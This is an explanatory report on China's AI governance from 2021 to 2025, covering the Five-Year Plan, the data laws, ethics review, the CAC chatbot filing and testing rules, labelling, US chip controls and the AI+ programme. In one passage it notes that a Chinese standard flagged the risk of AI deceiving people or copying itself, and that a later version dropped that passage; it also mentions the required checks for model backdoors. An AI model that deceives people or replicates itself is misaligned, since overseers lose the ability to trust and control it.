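# AI policy in China under the 14th Five-Year Plan, 2021 to 2025

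## What did the 14th Five-Year Plan say about AI, and who makes AI policy in China?

The Communist Party leadership, the cabinet and a handful of ministries and agencies jointly make China's artificial intelligence policy, and they both promote the technology and control it. Between 2021 and 2025 they issued binding rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots, began a national programme to spread AI through the economy, and proposed international rules. China had no general AI law during this period. The 14th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted in March 2021, provided the policy framework for those years.

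A Five-Year Plan sets out the Chinese state's economic and social priorities for five years. It directs officials, and companies cannot violate it as they can a statute. The National People's Congress' *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021) sets twenty main indicators and labels each one "binding" or "anticipated". Eight are binding, including carbon emissions per unit of GDP and grain production capacity, and governments must deliver these on schedule with public resources. For the twelve anticipated indicators, the state relies mainly on companies, and officials must provide them with favourable policy and legal conditions. Provinces, cities and counties write their own plans, and provincial plans must agree with the national one before they are submitted for approval. The government reports on progress at mid-term and at the end to the Politburo Standing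 Committee, the Party's top leadership group. Results also count in the evaluation of departments and individual cadres, so local officials have a career reason to pursue the Plan's priorities even where there is no binding target.

### AI in the text of the Plan

AI comes first in the Plan's table of seven frontier research fields, ahead of quantum information and integrated circuits. The two-sentence entry, headed "new generation AI", commits the state to breakthroughs in basic theory, to dedicated chips, and to open-source platforms such as deep learning frameworks, the software libraries programmers use to build and train neural networks. It also lists areas for innovation: learning, inference and decision-making; images; voice and video; and natural language. The Plan also includes AI among the fields for a new set of national laboratories.

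The chapter on the digital economy lists AI sixth of seven "key industries", after cloud computing, big data, the internet of things, the industrial internet and blockchain. The tasks there are more practical and include datasets for key industries, smart medical equipment and delivery vehicles. The order may not be a ranking, but the planners evidently saw AI as one digital technology among several, twenty months before the release of ChatGPT. The AI+ programme of 2024 and 2025 later gave it a much larger place.

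Two of the plan's twenty indicators relate to AI. Research and development spending was to grow by more than 7% a year, which compounds to about 40% over five years, and the core digital industries were to grow from 7.8% of GDP in 2020 to 10% in 2025. Both targets are anticipated, not binding. Neither measures AI separately, so meeting both would be little evidence of how AI had developed.

The Plan also included regulation of AI, well before chatbots gave regulators a new reason for it. It called for faster work on basic laws for data security and personal information, and for a regulatory framework covering autonomous driving, online healthcare, financial technology and smart delivery, with better ethical review rules. It named the United Nations as the main channel for international digital rules, with the UN Charter as the basis.

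Both the promotion and the regulation of AI go back to the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. A surge of industry activity and policy support followed, according to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2023). *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI* describes the plan's timetable for rules: the first ethical norms and policies by 2020, the first laws and a capacity for security assessment by 2025, and a more complete system by 2030.

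### Who makes the policy

The Party centre, meaning the Central Committee and its general secretary, Xi Jinping, decides what counts as a problem. In December 2020 the Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes for the first time in a policy document. Sheehan found little sign that Xi dictated the rules that followed. State media did not credit Xi with directing them, and many provisions trace back to academics and think tanks. This evidence rests partly on what state media did not report, and it stops in mid-2023, but it fits the rules, which contain compromises that Xi's personal interventions usually lack.

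The State Council, which ranks below the Party centre, issues regulations and submits draft laws to the legislature. The ministries and agencies under it do most of the drafting on AI, and they compete for influence.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the first wave of binding rules, a role that suited an agency whose original job was to control online content. According to Sheehan, the CAC gets an issue before the Central Committee, drafts the rule with experts from think tanks attached to other ministries, and then brings those ministries in as co-signatories. Co-signing gives the ministries a stake in the rule and gives the CAC more means of enforcing it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology co-signed the rules on recommendation algorithms and on deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for media that algorithms generate or alter. The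 Ministry of Science and Technology, which had played a large part in the 2017 plan and is responsible for research and ethics, signed neither.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, was also absent from both. In 2023 it was one of seven agencies that issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the rules for chatbots and similar services open to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the content regulator, had drafted these rules alone, but from then on a ministry responsible for growth was also involved. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, turns the CAC's rules into technical requirements that engineers can test.

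The word *anquan* in these bodies' documents means both "safety" and "security", and in AI policy it covers the control of content as well as accidents and misuse. Translators usually render it as "security" in the name of the self-assessment that developers must complete for certain algorithms, though Sheehan points out that "safety" is equally possible. An English reader cannot tell from the name whether such an assessment checks for forbidden political speech, leaks of private data or system malfunctions, and it often checks for several of these.

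### Which instruments bind companies

Chinese policy documents differ greatly in legal force, and their titles are a poor guide to it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, distinguish four tiers: laws, administrative regulations, departmental rules (with local regulations beside them) and normative documents. Technical standards exist alongside these tiers, and Party opinions and ethical norms also influence behaviour.

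| Instrument | Issuer | Example | Force for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Data Security Law (2021) | Binding |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Network data security regulation (in force January 2025) | Binding |
| Departmental rules | Ministries and agencies, often jointly | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding |
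| Normative document | Ministries and agencies | Ethics Review Measures (2023) | Sets duties; penalties come from other laws |
| Mandatory standard | Standards authorities | One AI proposal by January 2025 | Binding |
| Recommended standard | TC260 and other committees | Most AI standards | Voluntary, but compliance is useful evidence |
| Joint Party and State Council opinions | The two General Offices | Opinions on science ethics (2022) | Indirect, through officials and later rules |
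| Ethical norms | Expert committee | Ethical Norms for AI (2021) | None |

Although recommended standards are voluntary, a company that follows one may gain a presumption that it has complied with the law, or at least favourable evidence in a legal dispute, according to Wang and colleagues. TC260's practice guides are weaker than these standards, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes them as practical guidance without binding force.

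As of January 2025, China had neither a general AI law nor an administrative regulation specifically on AI. Its national rules on algorithms and AI were third-tier departmental rules issued by the CAC and its co-signatories. These rules drew their legal authority from more general higher-tier legislation, especially two laws that the legislature passed within months of adopting the Plan.

### The two data laws of 2021

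The Data Security Law came into force on 1 September 2021 and covers any record of information, electronic or not. Its main contribution to AI regulation is a system for classifying data. Under Article 21, the state grades data by its importance to the economy and society and by the damage that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused it (*Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, 2021). Ministries and regions then draw up catalogues of "important data" for their own fields. The law does not define the term. A company that wants to train a model on hospital records or road maps therefore depends on what that sector's catalogue includes and whether the regulator has finished it.

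Anyone who handles important data must name the people responsible for its security, carry out regular risk assessments and send the reports to the authorities. Separate rules govern its transfer abroad. Stricter rules apply to "core" data, which affects national security or vital parts of the economy. Those who neglect the general security duties or the risk assessments can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,700 to $77,000 at the 2021 exchange rate), or up to 2 million yuan if the consequences are serious. For core data, the maximum fine is 10 million yuan. These fines are small for a large technology company, so the authorities' power to suspend its business or revoke its licence is the more serious threat.

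The second law, the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), gives individuals rights of their own, while the first mainly protects the state and the public interest. The Standing Committee adopted it on 20 August, with effect from 1 November. Companies need a legal basis to process personal information, such as consent, the performance of a contract or the reasonable use of information that a person has already made public. Consent must be voluntary, explicit and fully informed, and companies must obtain it again if they change the purpose of the processing. This affects AI developers, who often want to train models on data that users provided for another purpose. Users may withdraw consent, and a company may not then refuse them a service unless the service needs the data. Withdrawal does not invalidate earlier processing,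 which seems to include completed training runs.

Article 24, on automated decisions, comes closest to an AI provision. Companies that use personal information to make automated decisions must keep the process transparent and the results fair, and may not charge people unreasonably different prices. If they personalise feeds or advertising, they must offer either a version that ignores the user's characteristics or a convenient way to refuse. People can demand an explanation of any automated decision that may significantly affect their rights and interests, and can reject such a decision if it was made by automation alone. The article does not define "unreasonable" or "significant". Four months later the CAC included similar rights in its rules on recommendation algorithms, including the right to switch recommendations off.

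### From ethical norms to ethics review

While the CAC wrote rules for online services, the science ministry's side of the government worked on research ethics, beginning with a text that had no legal force. The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, an expert body linked to the ministry, published *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) on 25 September. It set out six basic demands: human welfare, fairness, privacy and security, controllability, accountability, and better ethical education. Under controllability, the most concrete of the six, people should be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and shut a system down, and AI should always remain under human control. The norms also make humans ultimately responsible.

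Eighteen further demands apply to those who manage, develop, supply and use AI. For instance, suppliers should tell users that a product contains AI and give them a simple way to leave the AI mode. *Anquan* is difficult to translate, and the English versions of the norms differ. One lists "security" among the norms' aims, while AGORA's archive copy, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), has "safety and security".

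The norms are not legally binding, because the expert committee that issued them cannot make law and did not try to. Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the document specifies no means of enforcement or punishment. Companies and universities may base more specific norms on it, but they do not have to.

In March 2022 the Party centre took up the subject in the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), a joint document from the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council. The Opinions cover all of science but single out life sciences, medicine and AI. Their five principles are human wellbeing, respect for life, fairness, reasonable control of risk, and openness. They do not include human control of AI, which had been prominent six months earlier.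 The Opinions made research institutions and companies police their own work through ethics committees, and put the science ministry in charge of the daily work of a national ethics commission. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding and access to state projects, and those who are Party members also face Party discipline. The two offices also called for legislative research on AI ethics during the 14th Plan period, so that important norms could become law.

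Ten bodies, including the science committee of the Central Military Commission, issued the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which took effect on 1 December 2023. The ministry's website classes them as a normative document, which ranks below a law. An organisation whose AI research touches ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee of at least seven members, including outsiders and people with a background in ethics or law. The committee checks, among other things, whether algorithms and models are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. It normally decides within 30 days, needs a two-thirds majority of those present to approve a project, and can later suspend an approved project.

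For seven kinds of research that first approval is not enough. The organisation must then apply to the provincial authority or the responsible ministry, which convenes at least five outside experts, and two thirds of them have to agree. Three of the seven kinds concern AI:

- systems that merge humans and computers and strongly affect a person's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness;
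- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The third category fits self-driving cars, for which legislators had wanted ethical review rules in 2021. The second closely resembles the test the CAC uses to decide which online services need filing and a security assessment, so one product could fall under both procedures. Article 34 of the Measures limits this overlap by waiving the expert review where an activity already needs state approval and ethical compliance is a condition of that approval. None of the three categories depends on how capable a general-purpose model is.

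The Measures set no fines and leave punishment to other laws and regulations. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued separate review measures for AI. According to the text in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, these keep the three AI categories almost unchanged, but the industry ministry now leads on AI ethics while the science ministry keeps overall coordination. They also name the laws under which the authorities are to punish violations, including both 2021 data laws.

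## What do the binding AI rules require, and how are they enforced?

Ethics review leaves most of the checking to an organisation's own committee, but under the CAC's rules for online services, officials now test public chatbots themselves before launch. The CAC introduced these requirements through three sets of departmental rules, which took effect in March 2022, January 2023 and August 2023. A company that wants to open a chatbot to the public must comply with all three.

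### Recommendation algorithms

The first set of rules grew out of a dispute about news. In 2017 the Party turned against ByteDance's news app Toutiao, which used an algorithm to choose what each reader saw. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) uses state media coverage from the time to show that the Party feared losing its influence over which stories people read. Other people's concerns later shaped the rules too. In 2020 a magazine article drawing on research by Chinese sociologists described how delivery apps set routes and times that endangered food couriers. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year the drafters had added provisions on scheduling workers by algorithm.

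The CAC published a draft of the *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* on 27 August 2021. Three weeks later, the CAC and eight other Party and state bodies issued opinions that gave general guidance for regulating online algorithms through 2024. The Provisions, which are binding, took effect on 1 March 2022.

The text never uses the term "artificial intelligence". It requires platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to manually adjust lists of top searches and hot topics to fit "mainstream value orientations". Users have the right to an explanation and the right to switch recommendations off, both similar to rights in the Personal Information Protection Law. They can also delete the tags a platform uses to profile them. Companies that schedule workers by algorithm must protect those workers' pay and rest.

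The Provisions also created the algorithm registry, which the CAC reused in both later sets of rules. It covers services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". Providers must file within ten working days of launch, so the registry began as a record of products already in use. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) used the registry's user manual to work out what companies must disclose: the name and source of every training dataset, whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and a security self-assessment. They found no sign that the state gets the code itself.

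The public sees far less of these filings than the CAC does. When the CAC released the first thirty entries in its algorithm registry in August 2022, Weibo's entry for its "hot search" list said only that the algorithm adds up search, discussion and sharing figures and multiplies them by an interaction rate, which users could have guessed. CAC officials were also still learning about the technology, and ByteDance's staff reportedly had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms to them.

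### Deep synthesis

Concern about deepfakes led to the second set of rules, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, which took effect on 10 January 2023. Face-swap videos had caught the public's attention, and regulators saw a threat to their control of information. The CAC adopted "deep synthesis", a milder term that Tencent had promoted, and gave the rules a much wider scope that includes generated text.

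Providers must check prompts and outputs, keep out "fake news", register users under their real names and label what their systems generate. If a tool edits someone's face or voice, the provider must remind the user to get that person's consent. Firms that supply the underlying technology to other providers must also file in the registry. Baidu therefore has two entries for its Ernie model, one for the consumer app and one for the version it sells to businesses.

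The CAC and its co-signatories signed these rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their wording already covered chatbots, but according to Sheehan, the CAC thought them inadequate because labels designed for fake videos do little about the risks of generated text, and because the rules applied only to services delivered over the internet.

### The generative AI rules, in draft and final form

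On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft rules that required a chatbot's training data and output to be true and accurate. No developer could have fully complied, because language models learn from text scraped from millions of websites and sometimes invent facts. The final Interim Measures were published in July and took effect on 15 August. *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes two further changes to the draft, one to its scope and one to the deadline for retraining.

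| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider ensures truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes "effective measures" to increase them |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Illegal output | Provider retrains the model within three months | Provider acts promptly, corrects the model and reports to the authorities, with no three-month deadline |
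| Scope | Wider than services for the public | Only services for the public in mainland China |

The change of scope probably mattered most to developers. Under Article 2 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a university or company may develop and use generative AI without following the Measures, as long as it does not offer the service to the mainland public.

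Chinese scholars pressed for these changes openly, in roundtables and articles that proposed specific amendments. Companies lobbied more quietly, especially Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its Ernie Bot a month before the draft. Officials also had their own reasons to listen, according to a 2025 Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese firms were behind, the United States had restricted chip exports, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023.

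Providers must still uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out material that incites subversion or separatism. Article 9 also holds them responsible as producers of the content their systems generate, which is a first in Chinese regulation according to Zou and Zhang. Earlier rules treated content producers separately from the platforms that carried their content, and a platform was liable only if it knew or should have known of an infringement. A chatbot company has both sets of duties, even when a user has done much to provoke an illegal answer.

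### How a chatbot gets to launch

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a company that wants to offer the public a chatbot built on a model it trained itself to complete a security assessment and an entry in the algorithm registry, much as the earlier rules did. In practice, the company also faces a second procedure that the Measures do not describe. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, written by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews between April and June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through this procedure. One of them explained that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

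The company normally starts with the registry entry, which the lawyers regarded as largely a formality. Because the chatbot is open to the public, the company then makes a generative AI model filing, which includes a self-assessment, its user agreement, its data annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial CAC accounts for testing the model before launch. If the officials are not satisfied, the company retunes the model and they test it again, sometimes several times.

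Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who runs the tests. Some believed that provincial offices do, others that these offices only forward the papers to Beijing, and a few had heard that the CAC hires outside agencies. No official document lists what the testers ask, but everyone interviewed expected political and other content controls to take priority.

For the self-assessment there are published pass marks. They first appeared in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document with the number TC260-003. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

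- violations of core socialist values, from subversion and separatism to violence and pornography (8 risks);
- discrimination (9);
- commercial violations, such as breaches of copyright and trade secrets (5);
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and likeness (7);
- inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information (2).

The company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and update it monthly. It also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the chatbot should refuse to answer and one that it should answer. The company then tests the chatbot on a sample of questions from each bank and scores the responses.

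| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" material |
| All training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| All training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
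| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A chatbot that declined every question about Chinese politics would do well on the refusal test but not on the last one, which includes questions it must answer about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The company therefore has to train it to give acceptable answers. The 90% mark is fairly lenient, since 100 of 1,000 sampled answers may contain a listed risk. Because the company writes the questions itself, a good score is weaker evidence than the result of the officials' own tests.

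A company without its own model can take a shorter route, but TC260 requires it to build on a foundation model whose filing is already complete.

In April 2025 the authorities turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in force since 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The pass marks are the same, but the 90% mark for answers is now in the main text, while the sizes of the question banks and the refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. The questions must cover every language the service supports, developers must check their models regularly for backdoors, and models that run on a user's own device need a module that screens their output. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

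The later standard dropped a passage from TC260-003 that told providers to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive people, copy itself, or be used to make malware or weapons. The standard is formally only "recommended". But according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, which noticed the omission, companies treat it as a requirement because they have to submit the keyword lists and test questions it describes when they file.

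### Registration or licence?

Two scholars disagree about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many AI firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan thought regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model.

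For a new public chatbot, the interviews support Sheehan's view. Officials get access before launch and can keep the product offline, as a licensing authority would, but they issue no formal refusal. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may repeat this process for a long time.

The number of filings has grown quickly. The CAC had accepted 64 services by December 2023, according to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). It accepted another 238 in 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*) and 446 in 2025, bringing the total to 748 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026).

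These figures do not settle the dispute, because a licensing system can also approve many applicants. A count of the companies still waiting would make them more informative, but the CAC publishes only completed filings. The news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to launch them.

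Zhang's description better fits products that call an already filed model. Local offices had registered 435 of these by the end of 2025, 330 of them in that year. One lawyer reported that the CAC had struggled with the volume of filings, and in August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs. So by the end of the period, a developer with a new public model needed something close to a licence, while a firm building on someone else's filed model could usually expect a lighter registration.

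### Labels on AI output

A chatbot's output must be labeled. The deep synthesis rules already required a hidden mark on all generated content and a conspicuous label where it might "confuse or mislead the public", but they did not define that phrase. After a voluntary guide in August 2023 and a public draft in September 2024, the CAC and its partners adopted the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025. These took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025.

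The company must now attach a label that people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" beside a picture, and another in the file's metadata, where software can read it.

Platforms have to check what people upload, and their duty depends on what they find:

- **Confirmed:** the metadata identify the content as AI output, and the platform adds a clear notice that it is.
- **Possible:** the metadata show nothing, but the uploader declares that AI made the content. The notice then warns that it may be AI output.
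- **Suspected:** there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation. It marks the content as suspected AI output.

The third category seems to allow for how easily metadata are lost, since even a screenshot removes them. It also requires platforms to judge doubtful cases themselves, and a wrong guess marks someone's real photograph as a suspected fake.

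### Enforcement after launch

The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers to the penalties in the cybersecurity, data and other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take technical measures, which in practice means blocking it.

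Day-to-day supervision resembles the older supervision of websites and social media. The CAC stays in contact with providers after launch, and its specialised teams have audited how reliably models give approved answers to politically sensitive questions, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Providers must employ people to monitor output, report illegal content to the authorities and repeat their safety assessment after important updates. The law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2024) reports that national and local offices were also using administrative penalties against generative AI services by late 2024.

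The concrete rules work better than the vague ones. Platforms added switches to turn off personalised feeds after the recommendation rules came in. But nobody can measure whether an app transmits enough "positive energy", and the Carnegie Endowment considers many such provisions too vague to enforce. On-device models are also difficult to regulate. AI Safety in China doubts that regulators can stop people from switching off the filters on an open-source model they run on their own machines.

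### Censorship or protection?

Critics see these rules mainly as a tool for censorship, and the tests are good evidence for that view. A provider's list of blocked keywords must contain at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each risk in the socialist values group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. There is no minimum for copyright, privacy or the use of someone's likeness. Sheehan takes the rules' other aims seriously but still ranks control of information as the first and overriding one.

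He replies to the critics that the rules also address problems people in China complained about. Couriers gained a claim to fair pay and rest, and shoppers gained protection against unreasonable price differences. A consent rule protects anyone whose face or voice a deepfake tool might copy. TC260 added that users must be able to keep their conversations out of training data in about four clicks at most. Scholars and journalists pushed for some of these protections, and the protections would look familiar in Europe.

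The rules both censor content and protect users, but the state has built much more enforcement around the censorship. Officials test a chatbot's answers before launch, while these rules provide for no comparable inspection of couriers' schedules or shoppers' prices. Individuals can complain to the provider or the authorities, but Zou and Zhang point out that the Interim Measures give users no procedure for appealing when a provider restricts or closes their account. User protections have continued to expand, however, and rules on AI companions followed in 2026.

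## How did the state promote AI under US chip controls, and why did it pass no general AI law?

While the CAC tested chatbots' answers, other parts of the government tried to secure the chips that chatbots run on. In October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The US government wanted to keep its lead in computing and slow China's progress, especially in military uses. Chinese AI developers relied heavily on Nvidia, the American company whose processors trained most large models.

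### Chips under export controls

The first controls covered chips above certain performance thresholds, so Nvidia designed chips that fell just below them. Its A800 was a version of the restricted A100 that exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A year later the Commerce Department tightened the thresholds, and Nvidia released the H20, which is better suited to running a finished model than to training one. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need and Chinese firms were struggling to produce.

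US policy then changed direction several times in 2025. The last change that year was the H200 decision, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

| Date | US decision | Effect on Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on the A100 and H100 | Nvidia offers the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Controls on the A800 and H800 | Nvidia offers the H20 and two weaker chips |
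| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | H20 sales need US approval |
| August 2025 | Approval of the H20 | Sales allowed; US government to take 15% of proceeds |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces approval of the H200 | A more powerful chip, for a 25% payment; licensing rule follows in January 2026 |

China had been trying to build its own chip industry since well before 2022, partly through a national investment fund known as the Big Fund. The fund's third and largest phase was established on 24 May 2024 with a registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), nearly as much as the first two phases combined. Zhang (2024), in *China Sets Up Largest of Three Chip-Focused Big Funds With USD47.5 Billion*, lists 19 investors. The Finance Ministry has the biggest stake, and state banks and local investment firms supplied much of the rest. The money is for the whole semiconductor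 industry, however, and Fortune (2024) reported that earlier spending had led to some notable failures and corruption scandals.

In February 2022, eight months before the US chip controls, the NDRC and three other central departments approved a plan for the "East Data, West Compute" network of data centres. Xinhua's *China approves mega project for greater computing power, digital future* (2022) reported that it would have eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Land and energy were running short in the east, and officials wanted western regions to process the east's data. State television expected the projects to attract more than 400 billion yuan a year for five years, according to Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West*. In 2024 the head of the National Data Administration put total investment so far at just over 200 billion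 yuan, with 1.95 million server racks, China Daily reported. The two investment figures may not count the same things, but investment seems to have fallen far short of the forecast. The usefulness of the racks for AI also depends on the chips inside them.

In 2025 officials began to discourage companies from buying even the American chips that US controls allowed. In September the CAC told Alibaba and others to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of these chips. The Financial Times at first reported that the order covered "all" of Nvidia's AI chips but later removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

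By November the government had gone further and required new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report, published by Free Malaysia Today as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators were to review those further along individually.

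China also put pressure on the United States by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which advanced manufacturers need. In July 2025 the US government dropped a new licence requirement for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing the magnets.

### What the controls did and did not prevent

The controls did not stop Chinese companies from building models nearly as good as the best American ones. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, used the H800 chip, which was legal to sell to China until October 2023. Other companies had stockpiled chips before the rules took effect, and Huawei used design firms as intermediaries to get TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, to make its Ascend AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment judges that the first controls had only a modest effect, although in late 2022 they looked like a threat to the survival of Chinese AI.

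US chip controls made computing power scarce. By mid-2025 there were reports that a shortage of high-end chips might delay DeepSeek's next model, and Chinese negotiators were reportedly asking for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory. China still lacked the most advanced chip-making machines. *China's next five-year bet on AI* (Arcesati) describes the resulting policy as mix-and-match, in which companies could use some foreign chips for demanding work while Huawei and others caught up. That would explain why officials blocked one Nvidia chip without banning them all.

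The chip shortage also gave the state a reason to support open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Few provinces could afford to train an advanced model, but many could adapt one from DeepSeek or Alibaba for local hospitals or factories. By August 2025 the State Council was encouraging universities to give students credit for open-source contributions and to count them in assessments of academic staff.

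### The response to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The model performed about as well as leading American models, which seems to have surprised China's leaders too. On 17 February Xi Jinping met business leaders in Beijing, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Jack Ma of Alibaba, which regulators had fined $2.8 billion in 2021. By holding the meeting, Xi signalled to officials throughout the country that private technology companies were back in favour.

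Local governments and state-owned companies hurried to install DeepSeek's models, often despite heavy debts. Doctors used the models to help plan treatment, hotels used them to answer customers, and officials used them to search for missing people. Provincial leaders had political reasons to join in, since a visible AI project could attract investment and show competence. A few months later, the newsletter ChinAI described this adoption as "shallow, narrow, and slow".

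Success also brought closer supervision. According to press reports cited by the Carnegie Endowment, some DeepSeek employees handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. Authorities in Zhejiang province screened investors before they could meet the company's management and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Leading AI researchers elsewhere were told to avoid travelling to the United States.

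### AI+

The programme to spread AI through the economy was already under way by then. The government had announced it in the annual Government Work Report, submitted to the legislature on 5 March 2024, which promised to "launch an AI Plus initiative" (Xinhua, *China to launch AI Plus initiative*, 2024). The promise took up part of one sentence, between big data and digital industry clusters (Xinhua, *Report on the Work of the Government (II)*, 2024). *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) dates the programme's launch to the Central Economic Work Conference nine months later, in December 2024. For more than a year AI Plus remained little more than a slogan, though provinces began to set their own goals. Liaoning, for example, aimed to have an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

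Details came in August 2025, in Opinions that the State Council (2025) addressed to all provinces and ministries. They cover six areas:

- **Science and technology:** large scientific models and shared datasets for research.
- **Industry:** AI in factories, farming and services.
- **Consumption:** smart cars, phones, robots and household devices, as well as AI assistants and companions.
- **Livelihoods:** virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis, and care for elderly people.
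- **Governance:** public services, disaster prevention and early warning for the police.
- **Global cooperation:** open technology and help for developing countries.

The best-known part of the document is its targets for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. The rate should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets cover the uptake of certain products, so the common summary that China wants AI in 90% of its economy is at best one interpretation. The Opinions do not specify whether the percentages refer to people, households or companies, or what counts as a new-generation device. Reaching 70% might be easy if every phone with an AI assistant counts, but it would be extremely hard if a factory must run on AI agents to count.

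In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan reports asking several people, including Chinese specialists in law or policy, whether the percentages applied to the six areas or to the whole economy. Their answers differed, and most added that the text was unclear. He thinks the targets are nearly impossible to meet and that their main purpose is to show officials what the leadership wants.

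The NDRC drafted the Opinions and coordinates the programme, which every region and department must carry out in a way that suits local conditions. The document sets no budget and gives no ministry a deadline. Sheehan compares such plans to a call and response, in which the centre names a priority and officials who want promotion look for ways to act on it. After the national AI plan of 2017, one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund, and a Beijing police district spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people. Many such projects waste money, but in his view earlier campaigns still sped up the spread of the internet and AI.

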